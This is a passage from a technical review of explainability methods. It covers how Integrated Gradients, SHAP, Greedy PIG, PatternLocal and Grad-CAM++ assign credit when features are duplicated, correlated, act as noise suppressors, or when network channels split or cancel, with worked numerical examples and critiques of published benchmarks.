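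The lasso tends to pick sparsely from correlated groups, as Chen and colleagues say, but it will keep two weakly correlated features if each adds enough information. Caraker and colleagues overstate this tendency by treating the lasso as always keeping one feature per correlated group, which makes the ratio between the two attributions infinite at any positive correlation. Chen and colleagues got their models to share weight among correlated genes by using the Elastic Net, which adds the lasso and ridge penalties.

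Gradient descent without a penalty preserves the initial difference between the copies' weights. Under squared error, the update to each weight is proportional to the prediction error times the feature's value, which is the same for both copies, so both weights always move by the same amount. Starting from (0.3, −0.1), training ends at (0.7, 0.3), and the attributions at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ are 1.4 and 0.6. Starting from (5.5, −5.5), it ends at (6, −5). Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, slowly reduces the difference. At a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001, 10,000 steps would remove about 1% of it.

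Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used those settings for networks on three tabular datasets in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They then took pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy and the same prediction for an input, and measured how many top-ranked features the two explanations shared. Integrated Gradients was one of their four attribution methods. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap, as the linear calculation would suggest. On images, the three sources differed less. The experiment did not vary the correlation between features, so it does not show how much correlation contributes to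 the disagreement.

Caraker and colleagues come closer to that question with the breast cancer data, though again with SHAP. Across 20 neural networks, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 37% for their tree ensembles. Because SHAP values for a network are estimated from samples, the order could change even if the networks were identical. To check this, they repeated the estimate 20 times on one network with new background samples. Only 11% of pairs were then unstable, and the order of largest perimeter and largest area never changed, although it had flipped at a rate of 40% between networks.

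How a tree model combines its trees greatly affects how evenly it uses correlated features. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, so the first feature chosen captures the signal it shares with correlated features. For a correlation of 0.9, the theory of Caraker and colleagues predicts that trees will use the leading feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the ratio in their simulations was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A random forest grows its trees independently, so different trees favour different features and the ratio approaches 1.

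### When the split changes within one model

In the linear examples, the split varies only from model to model. A nonlinear model can reverse it between two almost identical inputs, as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does near $x_1 = x_2$. Suppose an alarm computes this maximum from two thermometers in the same room. With a zero baseline, the second thermometer gets all the credit at (2, 2.001) and the first gets it all at (2.001, 2), even though a difference of 0.001 is probably measurement noise.

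If the readings are exactly equal, the split depends on which library routine computes the maximum. Some routines divide the gradient equally among tied inputs, and others give it all to one.

The sharper the crease, the more abruptly credit moves between the features. A common smooth substitute for the maximum is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2})$, which approaches it as $\beta$ grows. At (2, 2.001), the second feature gets 50% of the credit when $\beta = 10$ and 93% when $\beta = 10{,}000$. The split becomes unreliable when the model distinguishes between the features on a scale finer than their noise.

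The minimum has the same defect, except that the smaller input gets all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a rule for DeepLIFT, called RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input half the credit. They tested it on simulated DNA, with a network that had to recognise whether a sequence contained the binding patterns of two proteins. When both patterns were present and the task required both, Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them no positive credit, and RevealCancel corrected this. The simulation inserted the patterns independently, with a quarter of the sequences containing both, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter neither. The failure therefore came from how the function combined its inputs, not from correlation in the data.

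### Deletion tests under redundancy

The saturated function of Shrikumar and colleagues can also be written as $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. At (1, 1), deleting either feature alone leaves $F$ at 1, so both look dispensable. Integrated Gradients does better because it gives each feature 0.5. Along the path from zero, the slope for each feature is 1 until the sum reaches 1 at the halfway point, and 0 after that. The two credits add up to 1, which is how much $F$ drops when both features are reset to zero.

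In the linear models, single-feature deletion errs in the other direction. Resetting the first copy in the (6, −5) model lowers the output by 12, from 2 to −10, and resetting the second raises it by 10. These changes match the attributions exactly because the test uses the same impossible inputs, in which one copy changes and the other doesn't. The test can't detect that an equally good model would have split the credit differently.

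Tests that remove or add features cumulatively avoid the first problem but have another. Adding a third, unrelated feature to the saturated function gives $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.4x_3$. At (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns the three features 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A good ranking should make the output rise early in an insertion test and fall early in a deletion test.

| Ranking | Output as features are added | Output as features are removed |
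|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 |

By area under the curve, the second ranking does best on insertion, because the second copy adds nothing once the first is in place, but it is the worst of the three on deletion. The first ranking does best on deletion, because both copies must be removed before the output falls by 1, but it is close to the worst on insertion. Redundancy alone can therefore make two standard tests give conflicting results for the same explanation.

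### Greedy PIG

In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) favor insertion. They want a small set of features that is enough to reproduce the output, and they say this aim does not suit users who want redundant features to get equal scores. PIG stands for path integrated gradients, their name for the standard method.

They object that the standard method scores all the features at once. They consider a function that depends on $t$ redundant features only through their maximum, and state that with a zero baseline each of these features gets the same attribution. Someone could therefore fill the top ranks with copies of the top feature, pushing other features off the list.

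The lemma needs two qualifications. First, the copies are tied for the maximum all along the path, where the maximum is not differentiable, so they get equal attributions only if the software splits the gradient equally among ties. Second, the copies share a fixed total, so redundancy can push either the other features or the important feature itself down the ranking. Suppose the original feature had an attribution of 10 and the next feature has 1. Nine copies would get about 1.1 each and fill the top nine places, but twelve would get about 0.83 each and all rank below the next feature.

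The remedy is to work in rounds:

1. Run Integrated Gradients from the current baseline.
2. Select the features with the highest attributions, and record those attributions.
3. Set the selected features to their actual values in the baseline.
4. Repeat with the remaining features.

In the three-feature example, the first round of Greedy PIG gives the features 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the method selects one of the two copies, say $x_1$. The new baseline is (1, 0, 0), where the saturated part of the function is already flat. The second copy now gets 0 and the third feature gets 0.4, so the ranking is $x_1, x_3, x_2$, which is the best one for insertion. The recorded values add up to 0.9, but the output rose by 1.4, so Greedy PIG does not satisfy completeness. Its scores are useful for ranking features but not for dividing up a prediction.

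### What "correlation" means in Greedy PIG

Axiotis and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of Integrated Gradients to its limited ability to handle "feature correlations". Their main lemma shows what they mean by this. Let $g(s)$ be the output when feature $i$ has moved a fraction $s_i$ of the way from baseline to input, let $\mathbf{1}_i$ be the point where only feature $i$ has moved, and let $H_{ij}$ be the mixed second derivative of $g$ in features $i$ and $j$. For twice-differentiable functions,

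$$\Big|\,\mathrm{IG}_i - \big(g(\mathbf{1}_i) - g(\mathbf{0})\big)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\max_{s,\,i}\Big|\sum_{j \ne i}H_{ij}(s)\Big|$$

The left side compares a feature's attribution with the effect of moving that feature alone. The right side measures interaction in the function, meaning how much the slope in one feature depends on the values of the others, and does not involve the distribution of the data.

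Features can interact inside a function without being statistically correlated, and the reverse is also possible. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, moving one feature alone from the baseline changes nothing, but Integrated Gradients gives it 0.5. The mixed derivative is 1, so this difference is as large as the bound allows, even if the features are statistically independent. In the (6, −5) model, the copies are perfectly correlated, but the mixed derivative is zero and the attributions of 12 and −10 equal the individual effects. Greedy PIG helps with features that substitute for each other inside the function, but it does not fix the arbitrary split in a linear model. After selecting the first copy here, it would still attribute −10 to the second.

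There is one setting in which the two meanings coincide. Axiotis and colleagues also apply their method to a model's loss over a whole dataset, in order to choose which features to keep. For linear regression with coefficients $b_i$ and squared error, the mixed derivative of the negative loss is

$$H_{ij} = -2\,b_i b_j\sum_n x_{ni}x_{nj}$$

where $x_{ni}$ is the value of feature $i$ in example $n$. For centred features, the sum is proportional to their covariance. Statistical correlation enters here because the function under explanation now contains the data.

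The reported gains are large on images. Axiotis and colleagues restored the top-ranked values of 1,466 ImageNet photographs on a grey background and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. Integrated Gradients and Greedy PIG each used 2,000 gradient computations per image, which Greedy PIG split into 100 rounds of 20.

| Method, on MobileNetV2 | Area under the insertion curve |
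|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.264 |
| Averaged over noisy copies of the image | 0.443 |
| Blur path | 0.190 |
| Guided path | 0.262 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 |

On a ResNet-50, the area rose from 0.394 to 0.926. But the test measures almost exactly what Greedy PIG maximises, so it favours Greedy PIG over methods with other aims. For one photograph of a tabby cat, the 15,000 values (a tenth of the total) ranked highest by Greedy PIG gave the correct class a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.00003 for those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients. A search over partly grey images may find values that activate the network in those images without showing what it relied on in the original photograph.

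Another experiment avoids this weakness. Axiotis and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and checked whether most of the top values for a class lay in the right quadrant. Over 25 grids, Greedy PIG succeeded in 83% of cases and Integrated Gradients in 66%. On Criteo, a tabular dataset of advertising clicks, they ranked the features with each method and trained new networks on the top-ranked ones. With ten features, the validation loss was 0.4627 for Greedy PIG and 0.4641 for Integrated Gradients. With 30, it was 0.4509 for Greedy PIG and 0.4533 for Integrated Gradients. These experiments support working in rounds, but none of them varied the correlation between features, so they do not measure how well the approach handles correlated data.

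### Raising the correlation on purpose

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) did vary it in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, in a setting where they knew the right answer. Their inputs are artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies, with 460 ocean cells on a coarse grid. They drew the maps from a normal distribution, using correlations between cells taken from real observations.

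The target was the sum of 460 piecewise linear functions, one for each cell. Each cell's contribution is the value of its own function, so every map has a known true attribution. This attribution corresponds to a baseline of zero, and Integrated Gradients would return the same values if applied to the true function.

To strengthen the correlations, Krell and colleagues mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which represents cells that are all identical. They did this nine times with increasing weights, each time starting from the previous result. By their formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the observations have a correlation of 0.10 in the first matrix, 0.94 in the sixth and more than 0.999 in the ninth. For each matrix, they generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. They trained ten fully connected networks on each set, differing only in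 their random initial weights, for a total of 360 networks.

They compared three explanations: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SHAP. They also tried LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, but dropped it because its results had practically no agreement with the truth. They did not test Integrated Gradients. However, an earlier benchmark of the same kind had found that it gave nearly the same results as input times gradient, so it is reasonable to infer that the findings apply to it too.

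For 100 validation maps per setting, Krell and colleagues correlated each network's attribution map with the true one, and the maps of different networks with each other. With 1,000 training maps, average agreement with the truth rose at first as the input features became more correlated, perhaps because smoother inputs made the task easier. It did not fall, as they had expected it to. But some explanations matched the truth better than before and others much worse, and this range widened sharply from the sixth matrix onwards. Input times gradient and SHAP showed the same pattern. The plain gradient agreed with the truth far less than either, which they had expected because it measures sensitivity.

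More data reduced the spread, and with a million training maps, agreement with the truth was close to perfect at every level of correlation. This result is probably optimistic for real problems. The training targets were exact outputs of the function, so the network could learn from even tiny differences between two neighbouring cells. Noise in real measurements would hide many such differences, and few climate records contain a million independent examples.

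The wider spread could mean that the explanations had become less accurate or that the networks had learned different functions. Krell and colleagues tested for inaccuracy in two ways. In one test, they reset 50 random cells to zero, repeated this 30 times, and checked whether the change in output followed the sum of those cells' attributions. In the other, they changed one cell at a time. Neither score generally got worse as the correlations grew, even though the attributions spread over more cells. They concluded that the explanations were still about as accurate as before, and that the networks had learned different ways to solve the same problem.

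Results from grouping cells support this conclusion. When Krell and colleagues combined cells into 2-by-2 blocks, agreement with the ground truth rose substantially, and the gain tended to be larger for more strongly correlated data. The networks seem to have disagreed mostly about which of several neighbouring cells to use. A comparison with blocks of randomly chosen cells would have helped to separate this effect from the smoothing that any averaging produces.

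The researchers got almost the same results from running SHAP on whole blocks as from adding up the values of single cells. They argue that the two calculations would have differed if correlation had distorted the individual values. The agreement is less surprising because the target was additive, and a network that has learned a sum of separate functions has little interaction between cells for the two calculations to treat differently. In an earlier study of FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog, explanations of the model depended heavily on the scale of grouping, and different scales could give opposite explanations. The agreement may therefore not hold for convolutional networks or for targets with strong interactions.

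### Is an unequal split an error?

If the networks really differ, their explanations should differ too. The attributions of 12 and −10 are useful to someone using the (6, −5) model. If the second thermometer starts to read 0.1 too high, the prediction falls by 0.5, whereas in the equal model it would rise by 0.05. An explanation that gave each copy 1 would hide this weakness. A large negative weight can also be useful when one feature cancels noise in another.

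Observational Shapley values would hide how a model weights the two copies. If the copies have mean zero, knowing either one reveals the other, so each gets 1 in all three models, even the one that ignores the second copy. Interventional Shapley values would show the difference between the models, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls them useful for debugging for this reason. For linear models, Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline gives the same numbers as the interventional version.

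This defence works for the linear models and for most of what Krell and colleagues observed, but it is weaker for the maximum. That model treats the two thermometers identically, so giving credit to only one of them makes a 0.001 difference between the readings look like a difference in importance. The attribution correctly reflects the slope along the path, but it wouldn't help someone decide which thermometer to maintain.

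The defence also doesn't cover statements that go beyond one trained model. Caraker and colleagues prove a simple theorem about this and have checked the proof by computer. They call a ranking of features faithful if it follows the model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts every pair in order (a different property from the completeness of Integrated Gradients). If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. A complete ranking must put one of the features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The argument applies to any attribution method, including rankings by the average size of Integrated Gradients values. A bank can truthfully report that its current model relied more on income than on the debt ratio, but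 it cannot promise that next month's model will do the same.

One remedy is to average the attributions over many retrained models and accept ties. In simulated data with groups of equally important features, Caraker and colleagues found that averaging over 25 models reduced reversals within groups to below 1%. Averaging took more models on the breast cancer data, where the order of largest perimeter and largest area still flipped in 30% of comparisons between averages over 25 models. They report no flips between averages over 50 models, but they had only 50 models to draw on, so this is weak evidence that the order is stable.

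Attributions averaged over several models no longer describe the single model in use. But Integrated Gradients is linear, so this average equals the attributions of a combined model that averages the models' predictions. Deploying that combined model gives an explanation that is both steadier and faithful to the model in use.

The other option is to report a total for the group. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) argues for scoring groups directly because splitting importance among near-duplicates can obscure the signal. It suggests forming the groups from expert knowledge, clusters in the data or the structure of the model. Integrated Gradients needs no new calculation for this, since its attributions can be summed. The total is reliable only if the group contains all the copies and the baseline resets them together. The attributions must also keep their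 signs until they have been added. For the three models at the start of this section, the signed attributions sum to 2 each time, but their absolute values sum to 2, 2 and 22.

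## Features that only cancel noise: the suppressor problem

When features are duplicated, many models are equally good. With a suppressor variable, there can be a single best model, and it still gives weight to the suppressor, which carries no information about the target by itself.

Suppose one sensor records a signal $z$, which is either 1 or −1, plus some noise $\eta$. A second sensor records only the noise:

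$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $F = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the readings are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros attributes 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. These sum to the correct output, but the −3 looks like strong evidence against a signal of 1, and the second sensor's reading provides no such evidence because it contains only noise. If the noise were −3 instead, the output would still be 1, but the attributions would be −2 and 3.

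If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, $x_1$ alone predicts the signal correctly 63% of the time, $x_2$ alone does no better than chance, and the two together are always right. Over many inputs, the average absolute attributions are 2.5 for $x_1$ and 2.4 for $x_2$, so a ranking by average size makes the sensors look almost equally important. Averaging over retrained models doesn't help, because every well-trained linear model has nearly the same weights.

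A different baseline can help. The baseline (3, 3) has the same noise as the input but no signal, and it gives attributions of 1 and 0. In the earlier example of age and blood pressure, this means comparing a patient with a healthy person of the same age. But the user must already know which feature is the suppressor.

### How the weights depend on the correlation

Wilming and colleagues studied a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the signal. The classifier with the lowest possible error is linear, with weights

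$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ only scales the weights to a fixed length. The table uses $s_1 = 1$. Its last column compares the root-mean-square attributions of the two features, with a baseline of zeros.

| $c$ | $s_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Accuracy | Attribution of $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
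| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.45 | 88% | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.78 | −0.62 | 95% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 100% | 0.71 |
| −0.8 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.57 |

The gradient equals these weights, so it assigns the suppressor nonzero importance whenever $c$ is not zero. In the last row, which Wilming and colleagues use as a warning, the suppressor's weight is twice that of the informative feature. That ratio depends on the units of measurement, but Integrated Gradients attributions do not. In this model, the suppressor's typical attribution is always smaller than that of $x_1$, although its attribution for a single input can be larger.

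Integrated Gradients assigns the suppressor an attribution of $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, which is non-zero whenever the noise is correlated and $x_2$ differs from its baseline value. Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared features, which do not follow from the definition of Integrated Gradients, but their conclusion still holds under these two conditions.

### Which other methods share the problem

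Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to an input that flips the decision) also credit the suppressor. So do partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies, and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does after someone shuffles a feature. Deletion tests cannot expose the problem. In the sensor example, resetting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, which seems to confirm the attribution of −3.

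The methods that give the suppressor zero importance relate each feature separately to the model's output across the data. The simplest is the activation pattern, the covariance between a feature and the output. In the sensor example the output equals $z$, so the pattern is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Another method, FIRM, measures how much the average output varies with a feature's value. Here the average output is 0 for every value of $x_2$, so FIRM also gives $x_2$ zero.

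A method can use the correlations in the data and still credit the suppressor, as observational Shapley values do. Given only $x_2 = 3$, the expected output is 0. Given only $x_1 = 4$, it is 0.42, because a high reading makes a signal of 1 more likely. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives 0.71 to $x_1$ and 0.29 to $x_2$. The suppressor, $x_2$, gets credit because it becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

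In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and both carbohydrates and diabetes raise the glucose reading. By their formula, a reading of 129 implies a 15% probability of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but over 99% after 10 grams, because a healthy patient would rarely reach 129 after such a small meal. Observational Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

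Their remedy is to compute each feature's contribution as if someone had set the other features from outside. A glucose level set that way gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a contribution of zero. The calculation requires a graph of which variables cause which, and the data alone is generally not enough to construct one.

### Tests on data with a known answer

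Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) introduced an early benchmark, first released in 2021, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each. The class affected the upper-left and lower-left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained linear classifiers and scored how well each method ranked the class-related pixels above the others, with 0.5 as chance.

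With a strong signal, the activation pattern and FIRM scored close to perfect, while LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation rated the corner with only the distractor above the corner with only the signal. The benchmark did not include Integrated Gradients, but the formula for linear models implies that it would credit the distractor too. The activation pattern had an advantage because the benchmark defined importance as association with the class, which is what the pattern estimates.

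If correlation causes the problem, removing it before training might help. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five transformations designed to remove or reduce correlation, using 16 attribution methods including Integrated Gradients. The models had to recognise shapes made of four blocks against smoothed noise. Three transformations raised the average scores almost to those for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gain varied by method and model.

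In the two-feature model, only partial regression brought the suppressor's weight to zero. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. For the two sensors, the new first feature is $x_1 - x_2$, which is the signal. The cancellation happens before the data reach the model, so an attribution to the "first sensor" hides the contribution of the second. On the images, partial regression was one of the two least effective transformations.

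### PatternLocal

The activation pattern gives one map for a whole linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted it to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model with weights $w$ to the network's outputs around the input, for example with LIME.
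2. Use it to compute a score $\tilde y = w \cdot x$ for each training example, and weight the examples by their closeness to the input.
3. Regress each feature on the score.

With a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2.

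Their worked example has two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a noise source $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1 s_2$. At $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 3$, its gradient is (2, 1, −1), and Integrated Gradients from zero gives (4, −0.5, −1.5). PatternLocal gives attributions proportional to (2, 1, 0), with zero for the suppressor $x_3$.

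The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but step 2 computes them only within a neighbourhood. In a very small neighbourhood, normally distributed features vary almost independently, so PatternLocal returns roughly the weights from step 1, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to reveal the correlation but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64-pixel images of block shapes. In the XOR task, the class depended on whether two shapes had the same sign or opposite signs. In the second task, the shapes appeared at random positions and angles. PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods on both tasks, although simple edge detectors matched or beat it on the second when the background was correlated. In the most direct test, the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with correlated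 noise in the XOR task. The errors of every other method grew, while PatternLocal's stayed stable.

The results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the share of importance that fell outside the lesions, a measure of false positives. It also shows how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1.

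| Method | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, top scores | Distance, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 97% | 0.166 | 83% | 0.102 |
| LIME | 97% | 0.171 | 98% | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89% | 0.101 | 54% | 0.166 |

Among the top scores, PatternLocal reduced LIME's share of false positives from 98% to 83%. Integrated Gradients had an even lower share, though it varied widely between scans, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. With all scores included, Integrated Gradients did better than PatternLocal on both measures. Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is therefore too strong.

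Two other things complicate the comparison. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of neighbouring pixels, while Integrated Gradients scored single pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods against the true locations, which a user would not have, and for Integrated Gradients they tuned only the numerical integration, not the baseline.

### Suppression is not the only cause of misleading maps

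*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) examined whether suppression explains the attribution maps of real photographs. Networks were trained to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer indicated the class.

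Integrated Gradients scores barely reflected this difference. Across the first two groups of networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 70% of the variation in the relative importance of the watermark area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2%. Suppression cannot be the main reason watermarks received importance, because they received the most in networks trained without them, which could not have learned to cancel them.

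Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow visually prominent structures. For Integrated Gradients, this may come partly from the common default baseline of zeros, which favours bright pixels over dark ones. When the researchers reversed the colour code so that bright pixels had low values, the watermark's importance fell in both groups trained with watermarks, although the pictures were unchanged.

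The analysis also discarded the signs of the attributions. An informative watermark should push the output towards "dog", while an uninformative one should have little net effect. Adding up the signed attributions over the watermark might have separated the two groups better.

### What should count as important

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. By this standard, the −3 for the second sensor is a false positive, and it can mislead readers, who will assume that an important feature is related to the target.

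The opposing view is that the model uses $x_2$, so a faithful attribution should show it. The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues expresses this view. If the baseline is (4, 0) and the input is (4, 3), only $x_2$ differs and the output falls from 4 to 1. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero attribution for $x_2$, while the association property requires zero. No method can satisfy both for this model, so better algorithms will not settle the disagreement.

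Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means when the output is statistically independent of it. If the noise rises, both readings rise and the output stays the same. The output changes only when one reading changes without the other. The model therefore uses $x_2$ to cancel the noise, and a single signed number cannot show that.

The association property also has a problem when features matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. If two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is their product, neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Likewise, no single pixel in the XOR images is associated with the class, yet the benchmark counts the pixels of both shapes as important.

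Counting features that are informative only in combination with others means counting suppressors again, because $x_2$ is also informative once $x_1$ is known. Telling suppressors apart from the other features in this group requires knowing how the data were generated. This supports Martin and Haufe's causal approach but limits it to problems with a known causal graph. Haufe also co-authored PatternLocal, the linear benchmark, and the whitening and watermark studies, so most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

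Which definition is appropriate depends on what the user wants to do.

| Purpose | Should the suppressor get credit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a biomarker | No | By itself, it reveals nothing about the disease |
| Deciding which inputs to keep | Yes | Without $x_2$, accuracy falls from 100% to 63% |
| Anticipating a faulty sensor | Yes | An error of 1 in $x_2$ changes the output by 1 |
| Looking for a shortcut such as a watermark | Yes, but its association with the target needs a separate test | A shortcut may fail on new data, while cancelling noise often improves predictions |
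| Choosing a treatment | Neither definition is enough | The question is what causes the outcome |

Haufe and colleagues accept the second use, noting that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses in order to remove the rest. For a protected attribute such as sex, an attribution can be a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show why the model uses the attribute. A hiring model might use sex to predict performance, or to remove a difference between men and women that has nothing to do with performance. A medical model might use sex to correct a reading for different normal levels in men and women, as the blood-pressure model used age. In that case, deleting sex from the inputs because an attribution highlights it would make the diagnoses less accurate.

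## Where Grad-CAM++ goes wrong when patterns or channels repeat

Integrated Gradients has trouble when two inputs carry the same measurement or cancel each other's noise, and Grad-CAM++ has the same trouble with channels. A late convolutional layer often has hundreds of channels, and training does not stop several from responding to the same pattern. A pattern can also appear at several places in the image and activate the same channel at each place.

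In Grad-CAM++, each cell with a positive gradient $g$ adds $g/(2 + gS)$ to its channel's weight, where $S$ is the channel's total activation. This formula implies that the map can mislead in three ways, but it doesn't show how often that happens in trained networks.

### Splitting one channel into two

Take a channel whose gradient is $g$, and replace it with two channels that have the same activations as the original but half the outgoing weight each. The next layer receives the same sum as before, so the network computes the same function. Each copy now has a gradient of $g/2$ and an unchanged $S$. Grad-CAM gives each copy half the old weight, so its map stays the same. In Grad-CAM++, the two copies together add

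$$2 \times \frac{g/2}{2 + (g/2)S} = \frac{g}{2 + gS/2}$$

for each cell, where the single channel added $g/(2 + gS)$. If $gS = 2$, the denominator falls from 4 to 3 and the pattern's heat rises by a third. More copies increase it further, up to a limit of $1 + gS/2$ times the original.

| $gS$ before splitting | 2 copies | 10 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.04 times | 1.07 times | 1.075 times |
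| 2 | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 20 | 1.83 times | 5.5 times | 11 times |

The correction for size causes this. The denominator reduces the contribution of channels with a large $gS$, and splitting such a channel produces several with a smaller $gS$, which are reduced less. Rescaling a channel doesn't change the map, because $gS$ stays the same when the activations double and the outgoing weights halve.

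Software scales the finished map, so an equal rise everywhere would not show. The map is visibly distorted when the network represents some patterns with more channels than others. Suppose two patterns in different parts of an image matter equally, and each has one channel with $gS = 2$. If the first pattern's channel is split in two, the second pattern appears only 75% as bright as the first.

The effect is probably small in most networks. On a sample image, Lerma and Lucas found that most values of $gS$ in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 lay between −0.2 and 0.15. When $gS$ is 0.15, splitting a channel in two raises its heat by 3.6%. For a ResNet-50 channel that contributes 0.01 to the raw score, the rise is 0.25%. The distortion is large only when a single channel contributes a large part of the score.

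### Channels that cancel

In the sensor example, the model subtracted one reading from another to remove noise. A network can subtract one channel from another in the same way. Consider a grid of four cells and a score that adds up all the activations, each multiplied by its channel's outgoing weight:

- Channel 1 has an activation of 2 in the top left cell and an outgoing weight of +1.
- Channel 2 is identical but has an outgoing weight of −1.
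- Channel 3 has an activation of 2 in the bottom right cell and an outgoing weight of +1.

The score is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, and all of it comes from the bottom right. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 1, −1 and 1, so the top left cell gets 0 and the bottom right cell gets 2. Grad-CAM++ gives channels 1 and 3 a weight of 4 × 1/(2 + 2) = 1 each, and channel 2 a weight of 0 because its gradients are negative. Both cells then get 2, so the top left looks as important as the bottom right even though it contributes nothing to the score.

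Partial cancellation causes the same error. If channel 2 has an outgoing weight of −0.9, the top left adds only 0.2 to the score. Grad-CAM shows it a tenth as bright as the bottom right, while Grad-CAM++ still shows the two as equally bright.

When Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the negative gradients, the average drop on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs rose from 19.5% to 32.4%. The increase is weak evidence that negative gradients are uninformative, because the modified version also used the coefficients where they are numerically unstable.

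Masking tests can also miss the failure, since leaving an irrelevant region visible often lowers the network's confidence only slightly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the same share of pixels from both methods' maps. Grad-CAM++ preserved at least as much of the network's confidence as Grad-CAM at every share they tried. So cancelling channels probably do not ruin the typical map, but they could still ruin a particular one, since these results are averages over many images.

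Cancellation deserves more attention than splitting, the other failure that involves several channels. Splitting changes the coefficients, which barely vary in VGG-16. The cancellation failure occurs because Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, which accounts for most of the difference between it and Grad-CAM. Software that calls its method Grad-CAM but discards negative gradients has the same problem.

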